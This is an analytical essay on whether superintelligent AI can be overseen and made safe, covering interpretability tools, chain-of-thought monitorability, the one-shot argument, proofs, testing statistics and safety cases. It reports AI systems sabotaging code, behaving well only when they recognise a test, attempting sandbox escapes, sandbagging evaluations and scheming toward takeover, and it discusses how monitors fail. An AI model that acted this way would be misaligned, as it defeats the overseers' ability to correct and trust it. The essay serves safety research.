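People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can still find out how many of her surgeon's patients survived, ask another surgeon, and refuse the operation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the political equivalent, in which legislatures give power to central banks, constitutional courts and regulators that know far more about their subjects than legislators do. The arrangement works because the legislature can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly held that people can have good reason to follow an authority without understanding its reasoning, as long as they can judge its track record.

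These cases count against premise 1. People can control an expert without a complete explanation of each decision if they can tell good results from bad ones and act on what they find.

Rost doubts that this would still work if the gap in ability were very large. He applies six tests to a superintelligence with limited governing powers, including whether people could hold it accountable and whether they could correct it or shut it down. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two, which are harder to fix, are that citizens could not follow the public reasons for decisions and that they would live permanently under a power they could not effectively contest. Rost also finds that checks which normally work independently start to fail together. Auditors, courts and voters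 cannot make up for each other's failures if they all depend on someone recognising a bad decision and nobody is able to.

The comparison with the surgeon fails in similar ways. Anyone can see whether a patient survived, but it may take decades to learn whether an economic plan was better than the alternatives. A second opinion comes from an equally skilled surgeon who may not share the first one's mistakes, but a superintelligence's only peers would be other AI systems, which the same company might have trained on the same data. Unlike a surgeon, a superintelligence might be able to prevent people from dismissing it. A good record under supervision is weak evidence of what a system would do once it no longer needed its supervisors' approval.

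So the comparison works for some uses but not others. Engineers could supervise a superintelligence that designs batteries, because they can build the batteries and test them. They would have much more trouble supervising one that sets national policy.

Yampolskiy discusses babies as another case in which the less capable party does well. They get much more intelligent people to look after them, but they aren't in control, and he thinks humanity may have to choose between being cared for and being free. Babies also don't have to make their parents care about them, because parental affection evolved long before they were born, and AI developers have no equivalent to rely on.

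### What overseers can see inside present systems

All supervision depends on monitorability, which is how well overseers can tell from a system's reasoning and behaviour what it is doing and why. Important evidence on both sides emerged in 2026.

In 2023, Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote that nobody could explain why an AI made any particular decision. That is no longer quite right. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and changes them layer by layer until it produces a word. The lens translates the numbers at an intermediate layer into words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, the researchers calculate

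$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, at the same position or a later one ($t' \geq t$). They average over 1,000 prompts, to separate words that the model is generally ready to use from those that happen to fit one text. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step then gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

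Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. The model was therefore using these patterns to get its answers.

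The lens also exposed hidden faults. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens picked up "secretly" and "fraud" even when the code looked unremarkable. In a staged test meant to tempt a model into blackmail, it picked up "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never threatened blackmail in the normal test, but it sometimes did when researchers suppressed the patterns connected with recognising a test. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, which overseers who read only its output would have missed.

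These explanations are far from complete, and Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic says the patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, although multi-step reasoning almost disappeared when the researchers removed them. The researchers also knew in advance which faults they had planted. A superintelligence might use concepts people have no words for, and this lens could miss them.

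Evidence on the other side came two months later, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Gizmodo quotes the safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well this method works for Astra. It also notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that, because of Astra's design, part of its reasoning is not in natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information, which broke the story, for causing undue alarm.

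OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaved less or that overseers noticed less. The company adds that the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. The Jacobian lens is an early example.

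Yampolskiy thinks people lose control of AI systems as the systems become more capable. Astra fits that pattern, but one model is weak evidence for a general law. And if Astra is harder to monitor because of a design that OpenAI could have rejected, it is better evidence of what companies are willing to give up than of what is impossible.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable, and he finds no proof that it is. Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to the precautionary principle, which requires companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to do. A drug regulator rejects an untested medicine without concluding that it is poison. Likewise, the lack of a proof could justify not building superintelligence yet, but it couldn't establish that no safe design exists.

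Anyone who claims that control is impossible has a burden of proof too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, pointed out that such a claim covers every approach that anybody will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. He also noted that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has a mathematical proof or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy set out to provide a proof, but much of the material he collects is of the second kind. Yudkowsky himself thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

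Repeated failure to find a solution is some evidence that there isn't one. Several years ago, Paul Christiano argued that this evidence was weak, because people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and it's hard to tell from early failures which will happen. Alignment may not be that clean a problem, and Christiano has since become much more worried. Yampolskiy reviewed the literature and found only opinions, with no rigorous proof on either side. One writer put the probability of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at 80 to 90%. Another gave humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years.

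Yampolskiy also argues that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, and that the first general AI will be "essentially randomly drawn" from the easiest to build. But most possible arrangements of steel would collapse, and engineers still build bridges that stand because they don't choose arrangements at random. His argument is stronger when developers don't understand why their designs work.

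Hunt takes a harder line than his co-author. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, so imperfect safety measures merely encourage irresponsible development. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that safeguards are either "good enough" or not. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the rise was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Neither figure could have come from the impossibility results, which don't provide probabilities.

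## Why safety might have to work the first time and then last indefinitely

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He is pessimistic because no such textbook exists and because he thinks people will get only one attempt.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their full thesis, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, is narrower than the title. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes the same position, though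 it calls extinction the "expected outcome" rather than a certainty.

### One attempt

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some level of ability, AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried.
2. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems below that level, because a failure above it could kill everyone.
3. The methods then have to work on a system above that level, in conditions nobody has tested.
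4. If they fail there, nobody gets a second attempt.
5. With present methods and understanding, they will almost certainly fail.

Someone could accept every line except the last and still expect developers to succeed on their one attempt.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares making superintelligent AI safe to launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, flew for 11 months and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics and could test the parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood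 its probe.

Being able to repair a system after launch helps, but the means of repair can also fail. Engineers could update the Viking 1 lander's software by radio. In 1982, six years after it landed on Mars, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, so nobody could undo the mistake. An off switch for a superintelligence could fail in the same way if the fault that made it necessary also affected the switch.

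Testing an AI system is also harder than testing a probe, because an AI system might be able to tell a test from a launch. Yudkowsky points out that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, since a thief who thinks ahead would return the ten. Similarly, a misaligned system that knew it was too weak to win would have reason to behave well until it was stronger.

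### Sudden change, goals and irreversibility

Reviewers disagree about what the argument has to assume. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) says it depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, from below human level to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a jump.

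Max Harms of MIRI takes Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He notes that in the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until well after people have lost power. He compares the problem to a killer asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers can use what they learned from earlier space flights, but if the mission fails, everybody still dies. In a reply to the post, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but maintained that the book's story needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

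Gradual progress affects how likely a lethal failure is, although Harms is right that it does not give anyone a second attempt after one. If progress is gradual, the last system that people can safely test will closely resemble the first one that could overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that lethal failure is nearly certain, so they have to show that even a small step between those two systems would probably go wrong.

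The evidence for a jump is mixed. MIRI points to the board game Go, where, within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* replied that this did not happen in chess, mathematics, essay writing or coding, and a defender of the text conceded that its wording was exaggerated. Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it has already spent years there. Automated AI research could still bring a jump. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, guesses that full automation would compress three to five years of progress into one. He gives a much larger acceleration a 10–20% chance in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

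Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely either. Yudkowsky's own example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to bring up troops. The Germans got through too fast for that, and France fell before it could extend the line. But as a commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out, Germany had only one attempt too, and its plan worked.

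According to the book, failure is likely because training does not determine a system's goals. It selects for systems that score well, and a system could do that with many different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with strange goals that would be easier to achieve without people in the way. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees that a superintelligence able to carry out long-term plans would mean "game over" if it didn't specifically want people to live happily. But she thinks the book should have done much more to defend some of its other assumptions.

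Collier doubts that the goals would be so strange. Today's systems learn from human writing, and their bad behaviour has had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter users because it keeps them talking, which is good for business. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She also notes that Yudkowsky had already concluded by 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he still expected programmers to write it by hand, so he could hardly have based this on how neural networks learn.

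Yudkowsky answers the point about human writing by saying that a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well but might not share them. This is possible, but it doesn't establish that a system trained on human writing would almost certainly have lethal goals. Collier accepts that the methods that tamed Sydney may not work on far more capable systems. In a review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus lists three questions that the book leaves open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

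The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether there is a single point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak replies in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that experience with AI so far does not fit this comparison. He also complains that they describe nuclear reactor and spacecraft accidents but leave out the reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely.

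Those successes are good evidence that engineers can get dangerous projects right. Experience with AI so far is weaker evidence, because less capable systems would seem the same whether or not a more capable one was going to cause a catastrophe. Still, a failure above the danger level would not have to be total. A system might attempt a takeover, do terrible damage and lose, and the survivors would learn from it. Yudkowsky accepts that people can imagine milder failures with a superintelligence, and claims only that a bad enough failure would be final.

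### Learning from weaker systems

Several safety researchers agree that there will be a first critical attempt and think people can prepare for it. Comments under *Irretrievability* collect some of their statements. Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano accepted the first and rejected the second. Sam Marks expected AI systems to try deceiving people before they were any good at it, which would give developers a chance to fix the problem. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about catching early attempts to take over.

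One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied in the same discussion that nobody disputes that people would learn something, and that Yudkowsky had always asked whether they would learn enough. That is a fair description of the disagreement, but it makes the question one of degree, and comparisons with space probes can't settle how much the lessons from weaker AI will carry over.

In the discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky argued that safety methods that work on weaker AI wouldn't carry over well enough to more powerful AI. He imagined a city raising a dragon. Its keepers have to get everything right when it is first strong enough to burn the city down, even if it takes a decade to grow up instead of a day. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He argued that a change of conditions doesn't show that a method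 will fail unless somebody can say which change would break it.

Yudkowsky then supposed that two dozen things change when a system becomes able to overpower people. Perhaps twelve of them appeared earlier in a milder form, and clever researchers foresaw another six. That leaves six surprises, and one might be enough to kill everyone. His examples of such changes include systems being smarter than humanity as a whole, being written by the previous generation of AI, and having options that no system had during training. But the numbers are invented, and some of the surprises might be harmless.

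Shlegeris's best point is that a system has to be quite capable to hide its intentions from its developers, but taking over the world is much harder. He sees no reason why methods for preventing such scheming should suddenly fail just when a takeover becomes possible. If systems start scheming while they are still too weak to take over, people can catch some of them and improve their methods. But he accepts that it is frightening if systems are already working against people, because a system clever enough to take over may also be clever enough to hide the evidence. Harms finds it hard to say whether the first dangerous superintelligence will behave much like its predecessors or be the first to scheme seriously.

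Early warnings help only if people act on them. Harms thinks developers already see "a steady trickle of red flags", none of them alarming enough to make most developers change course. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would wait, even if a few more years of testing would solve the problem.

Some critics think the length of the warning period matters a great deal. One of them estimated that a takeover would be about three times less likely if roughly human-level systems existed for three years before superintelligent ones, because people could use those systems for safety work. MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, asks how anyone can be confident that all such work will be insufficient. Another commenter asked how anyone can be confident that it will be enough. Both questions are fair, since the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts extinction and on any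 company that promises safety.

### AI systems that check one another

People may not have to restrain a rogue superintelligence alone if other AI systems help. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The assistant would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview, using language models to identify each speaker's premises.

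Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume there will be only one superintelligence. In a passage from their book that Harms quotes, they imagine thousands, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would bring victory. Yudkowsky adds that systems intelligent enough to rebel are intelligent enough to bargain with one another. They could settle on an arrangement in which none could do better without making another worse off. If none of them cared about people, they would have no reason to include us.

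But this reply assumes that every powerful system is misaligned. If even one had human survival as a goal and was strong enough to be worth bargaining with, the others might have to agree to let people live. LeCun's plan works only if enough of the defending systems are aligned and can keep up with the attackers. Yudkowsky is right that the whole arrangement of AI systems watching one another would still have to work the first time. It could, however, survive the failure of one system.

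### Laboratories, permits and other bottlenecks

A superintelligence might have a clear goal and still lack the means to achieve it. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) distinguishes intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system is able and permitted to take. A highly intelligent system without relevant facts can't invent much, and one that can't act or communicate has almost no effect on the world. For a catastrophe to happen within days or weeks, a superintelligence would have to already have the necessary knowledge or gain it quickly, quickly turn it into control, and then misuse that control.

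Luuk's main argument concerns experiments. He models an intelligent system as one that is good at choosing which idea to test next. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

Suppose that one idea in ten is useful. An ordinary researcher with $\beta = 0.1$ picks a useful idea 19% of the time, and a superintelligence with $\beta = 0.9$ does so 91% of the time, so it makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas get rarer, but never exceeds a factor of 9, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$. Each test takes the same amount of time for both. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field with slow experiments, compared with 9.4 in a digital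 one.

Institutions can also add delays. Requiring authorisation for some steps in the digital field cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligence wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time than of the researcher's.

Luuk's model limits the speedup because it defines greater intelligence only as choosing better ideas. A real superintelligence might also design faster experiments, learn more from each result or persuade an official to skip the authorisation. Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and that a system might not need to invent anything if something capable of causing a catastrophe already existed behind weak security. People might also give a system control of factories or weapons.

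The bottlenecks make it less likely that a superintelligence could gain power overnight by inventing new physical technology, but they don't rule out a takeover that takes years. Luuk recommends restricting what AI systems may do and keeping dangerous knowledge away from them. Those measures could give people time to notice a problem, but that would help only if they could still stop the system.

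### Safety that has to last

Roman Yampolskiy argues that even if the first superintelligence turns out to be safe, people would need it, and everything that came after it, to stay safe forever. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, an imaginary device that runs forever without fuel. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his argument, from another interview on the same podcast, guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done this for any complex software. The systems would also keep learning, rewriting themselves and meeting people who wanted to misuse them. A system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody trying to verify it could reach them. And when the risk is existential, people cannot recover from a mistake as they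 can from an ordinary cyberattack.

The comparison is too strong. Perpetual motion would violate the law of conservation of energy, but no known law prevents a long run of safety. A perpetual motion machine must also run without outside energy, whereas people could keep inspecting and repairing an AI system. And software can be safe enough even if it has bugs. Its safety depends on how often a fault would be both catastrophic and impossible to correct in time.

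Yampolskiy is on firmer ground about how small risks add up. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is $p$ each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a constant risk of 1% a year, the total risk over a century is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually brings the total close to 100%.

This changes if the yearly risk falls. Suppose it is 1% in the first decade and halves at the start of each new one. The total risk then levels off at about 18%. (If the yearly risk fell smoothly instead of in steps, the total would level off at 13–14%.) People could therefore have a good chance of surviving indefinitely even if the yearly risk never reached zero.

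But the risk has to fall fast enough. The last row of the table shows what happens if the yearly risk is 1% in the first decade, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. The yearly risk keeps shrinking, but the total risk still creeps towards 100%.

| Yearly risk | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
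| Constant 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1%, halving each decade | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% divided by the number of the decade | 10% | 25% | 41% |

These rates only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the real one. The real rate may fall, because researchers could learn from experience and an aligned superintelligence could help them detect and contain dangerous ones. But it could also stay high or rise, because AI systems would keep getting more capable and more people might be able to build them. Each new generation could also differ so much from the last that its developers would again have to make it safe on the first try.

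According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what present AI can do, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures.

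## What could count as assurance: proofs, safety cases, tests and help from AI

If nobody could recover from a superintelligence that went wrong, people would need good grounds for trusting it before they switched it on. They could try to prove it safe, test it many times, assemble the evidence into a safety case, or get other AI systems to do the safety research. These methods overlap, since a safety case can include proofs and test results, and AI can help produce both.

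### Proving a system safe

The most ambitious plan is called "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee derived from three components. A *world model* describes the system's surroundings and how its actions would affect them. A *safety specification* states what must not happen. A *verifier* then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

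Suppose the specification for an AI that runs a power grid says that no hospital may lose power for more than ten seconds. The world model would cover the lines, the generators, the weather and the demand for electricity, and the verifier would prove that the AI meets the specification under any conditions the model allows. Engineers don't have to predict demand exactly. If real demand stays between 20 and 50 gigawatts, they can let the model range from 10 to 70, and a proof for the wider range also covers the real one. However, the system may then keep more generators in reserve than it needs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends deliberately overstating uncertainty in this way where feasible. It also says the model doesn't have to be complete, because the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use.

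The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2023, in "Provably Safe Systems", that proof is the only path to AI that people can reliably control. Their case is roughly this:

1. No intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible, so a correct proof binds a superintelligence as firmly as it binds a pocket calculator.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. People can let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, and trust only a small checking program.
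3. Neural networks are too tangled to prove much about, but AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can handle.
4. Computer chips could refuse to run any program that arrives without a valid proof.

The second step is the best part of the argument. The proof for the seL4 operating-system core took years of skilled work, and a capable AI could do most of it without anyone having to trust the AI. The third step is much more speculative. Existing tools can read only a fraction of what happens inside a language model, and nobody knows whether an ability such as negotiating a contract could be rewritten as code short and orderly enough to verify.

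Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model and the measurements behind it are accurate. To prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful, for example, engineers would need a model of what every possible sequence could do in a human body, and biologists are far from having one.

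Engineers can exaggerate the danger again and have the model treat every unfamiliar sequence as deadly. The machine would then make only sequences from an approved list, which might be acceptable for a DNA printer. But an AI meant to run an economy or invent medicines would be barred from doing almost anything, because almost every action could have harmful effects that the model couldn't rule out.

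A model can also leave out a route that nobody thought of. Security researchers have sent data from isolated computers by varying the speed of the cooling fans. A proof that a system can't send messages over the network would still be valid if the system sent them this way.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a leading AI model. Proofs have so far succeeded with small, well-specified software. Proof can still be useful, because engineers could verify the software that confines an AI system even if they can't verify the system itself.

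### Testing and the rule of three

Testers don't need a theory of the world, but they need a great many tests. Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

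The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So a limit of 1% requires 300 clean trials, and a limit of one in a million requires three million.

Testing is therefore good at finding common faults. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, a developer who ran 200 tests would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Tests are less likely to catch rare faults, which can still cause many failures in a widely used system. If people gave a system a billion tasks a year, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a year.

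The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer who writes 100 scenarios and rewords each 30,000 times can run three million trials, but if the system's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they provide little more evidence than 100 trials would.

The worst problem is that a system might behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it never fails when it recognises one, and fails at a rate $f$ the rest of the time. If it recognises a fraction $q$ of the tests, its failure rate under testing is only $(1-q)f$. A clean record then gives

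$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

If a system never recognises a test, three million trials without a failure put an upper limit of one in a million on its failure rate. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the limit rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no limit, however many are run.

The developer doesn't know $q$ either, and a system trying to pass would have a reason to hide that it had recognized a test. Realistic tests reduce the problem, as do tools that look inside the model for signs of recognition. But nobody can safely give a system even one real chance to take power, let alone three million.

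### Safety cases

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, says current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. Asianet Newsable reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. Such industries often require a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They criticise how AI alignment researchers have used the idea and want the field to rethink its foundations.

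*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to argue for a weak system, but a superintelligence could do almost anything its surroundings allowed. Its developer would have to rely on the other three arguments, which are harder to support with evidence.

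Well before superintelligence, developers may no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deliberately do badly on tests of that ability. Developers could learn very little from such a model's low score.

An assessment now under way at OpenAI shows what the structure looks like. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. Put into the form of a safety case, they would support the conclusion that the model is not secretly undermining its developers' safeguards:

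| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, grading rules and records of changes | A grader rewarded a trick that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Results from people and programs trying to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Activity logs and flagged incidents | The monitors missed an attempt |
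| Overseers could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials of the monitors on known misbehaviour | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

A table like this is useful even when empty, because it shows which entries depend on others. If overseers can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the lack of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged a loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which affects both of the last two rows.

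OpenAI set out its own plans on 29 September 2026 in a post called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures of three kinds:

- For alignment, OpenAI would review training data by machine and by hand, and penalise models that cheat on their tasks. It would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, since rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its plans.
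- For containment, it would attack its own sandboxes with models taken from current training runs, then close the gaps that they find.
- For monitoring, it would watch the agents live, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. It would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also reports that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and that staff could raise objections beforehand. OpenAI would investigate misalignment incidents and publish its findings.

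The precautions on this list are sensible, but a safety case also needs an argument that they make the risk low enough. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as AI becomes more capable. The guidelines also don't cover the use of models after training. thezvi considers the list far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, presumably because a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

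By November, OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it has since proposed industry-wide capability limits tied to the strength of developers' safeguards.

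OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may hold. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of four layers has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if there is also a 1% chance that something defeats all four at once, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred times higher. A misaligned system that understood every layer could defeat them all in this way.

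Assurance also has to be open to outside checking. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to complement its safety cases. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training records and unreleased models, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so. This arrangement is much better than asking the public to take OpenAI's word. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

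### Getting AI to do the safety research

AI companies hope that AI will help with alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether language models, which already help to build their successors, could also help to align them. The most encouraging evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

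The automated researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and a willingness to help with harmful requests. For each fault, four AI "librarians" surveyed earlier research, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, a researcher wrote a short paper describing its proposed method, and a monitoring model checked the code. The researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The five researchers could read one another's results.

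The score on each safety benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method couldn't score well by excelling on one benchmark and failing completely on another. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

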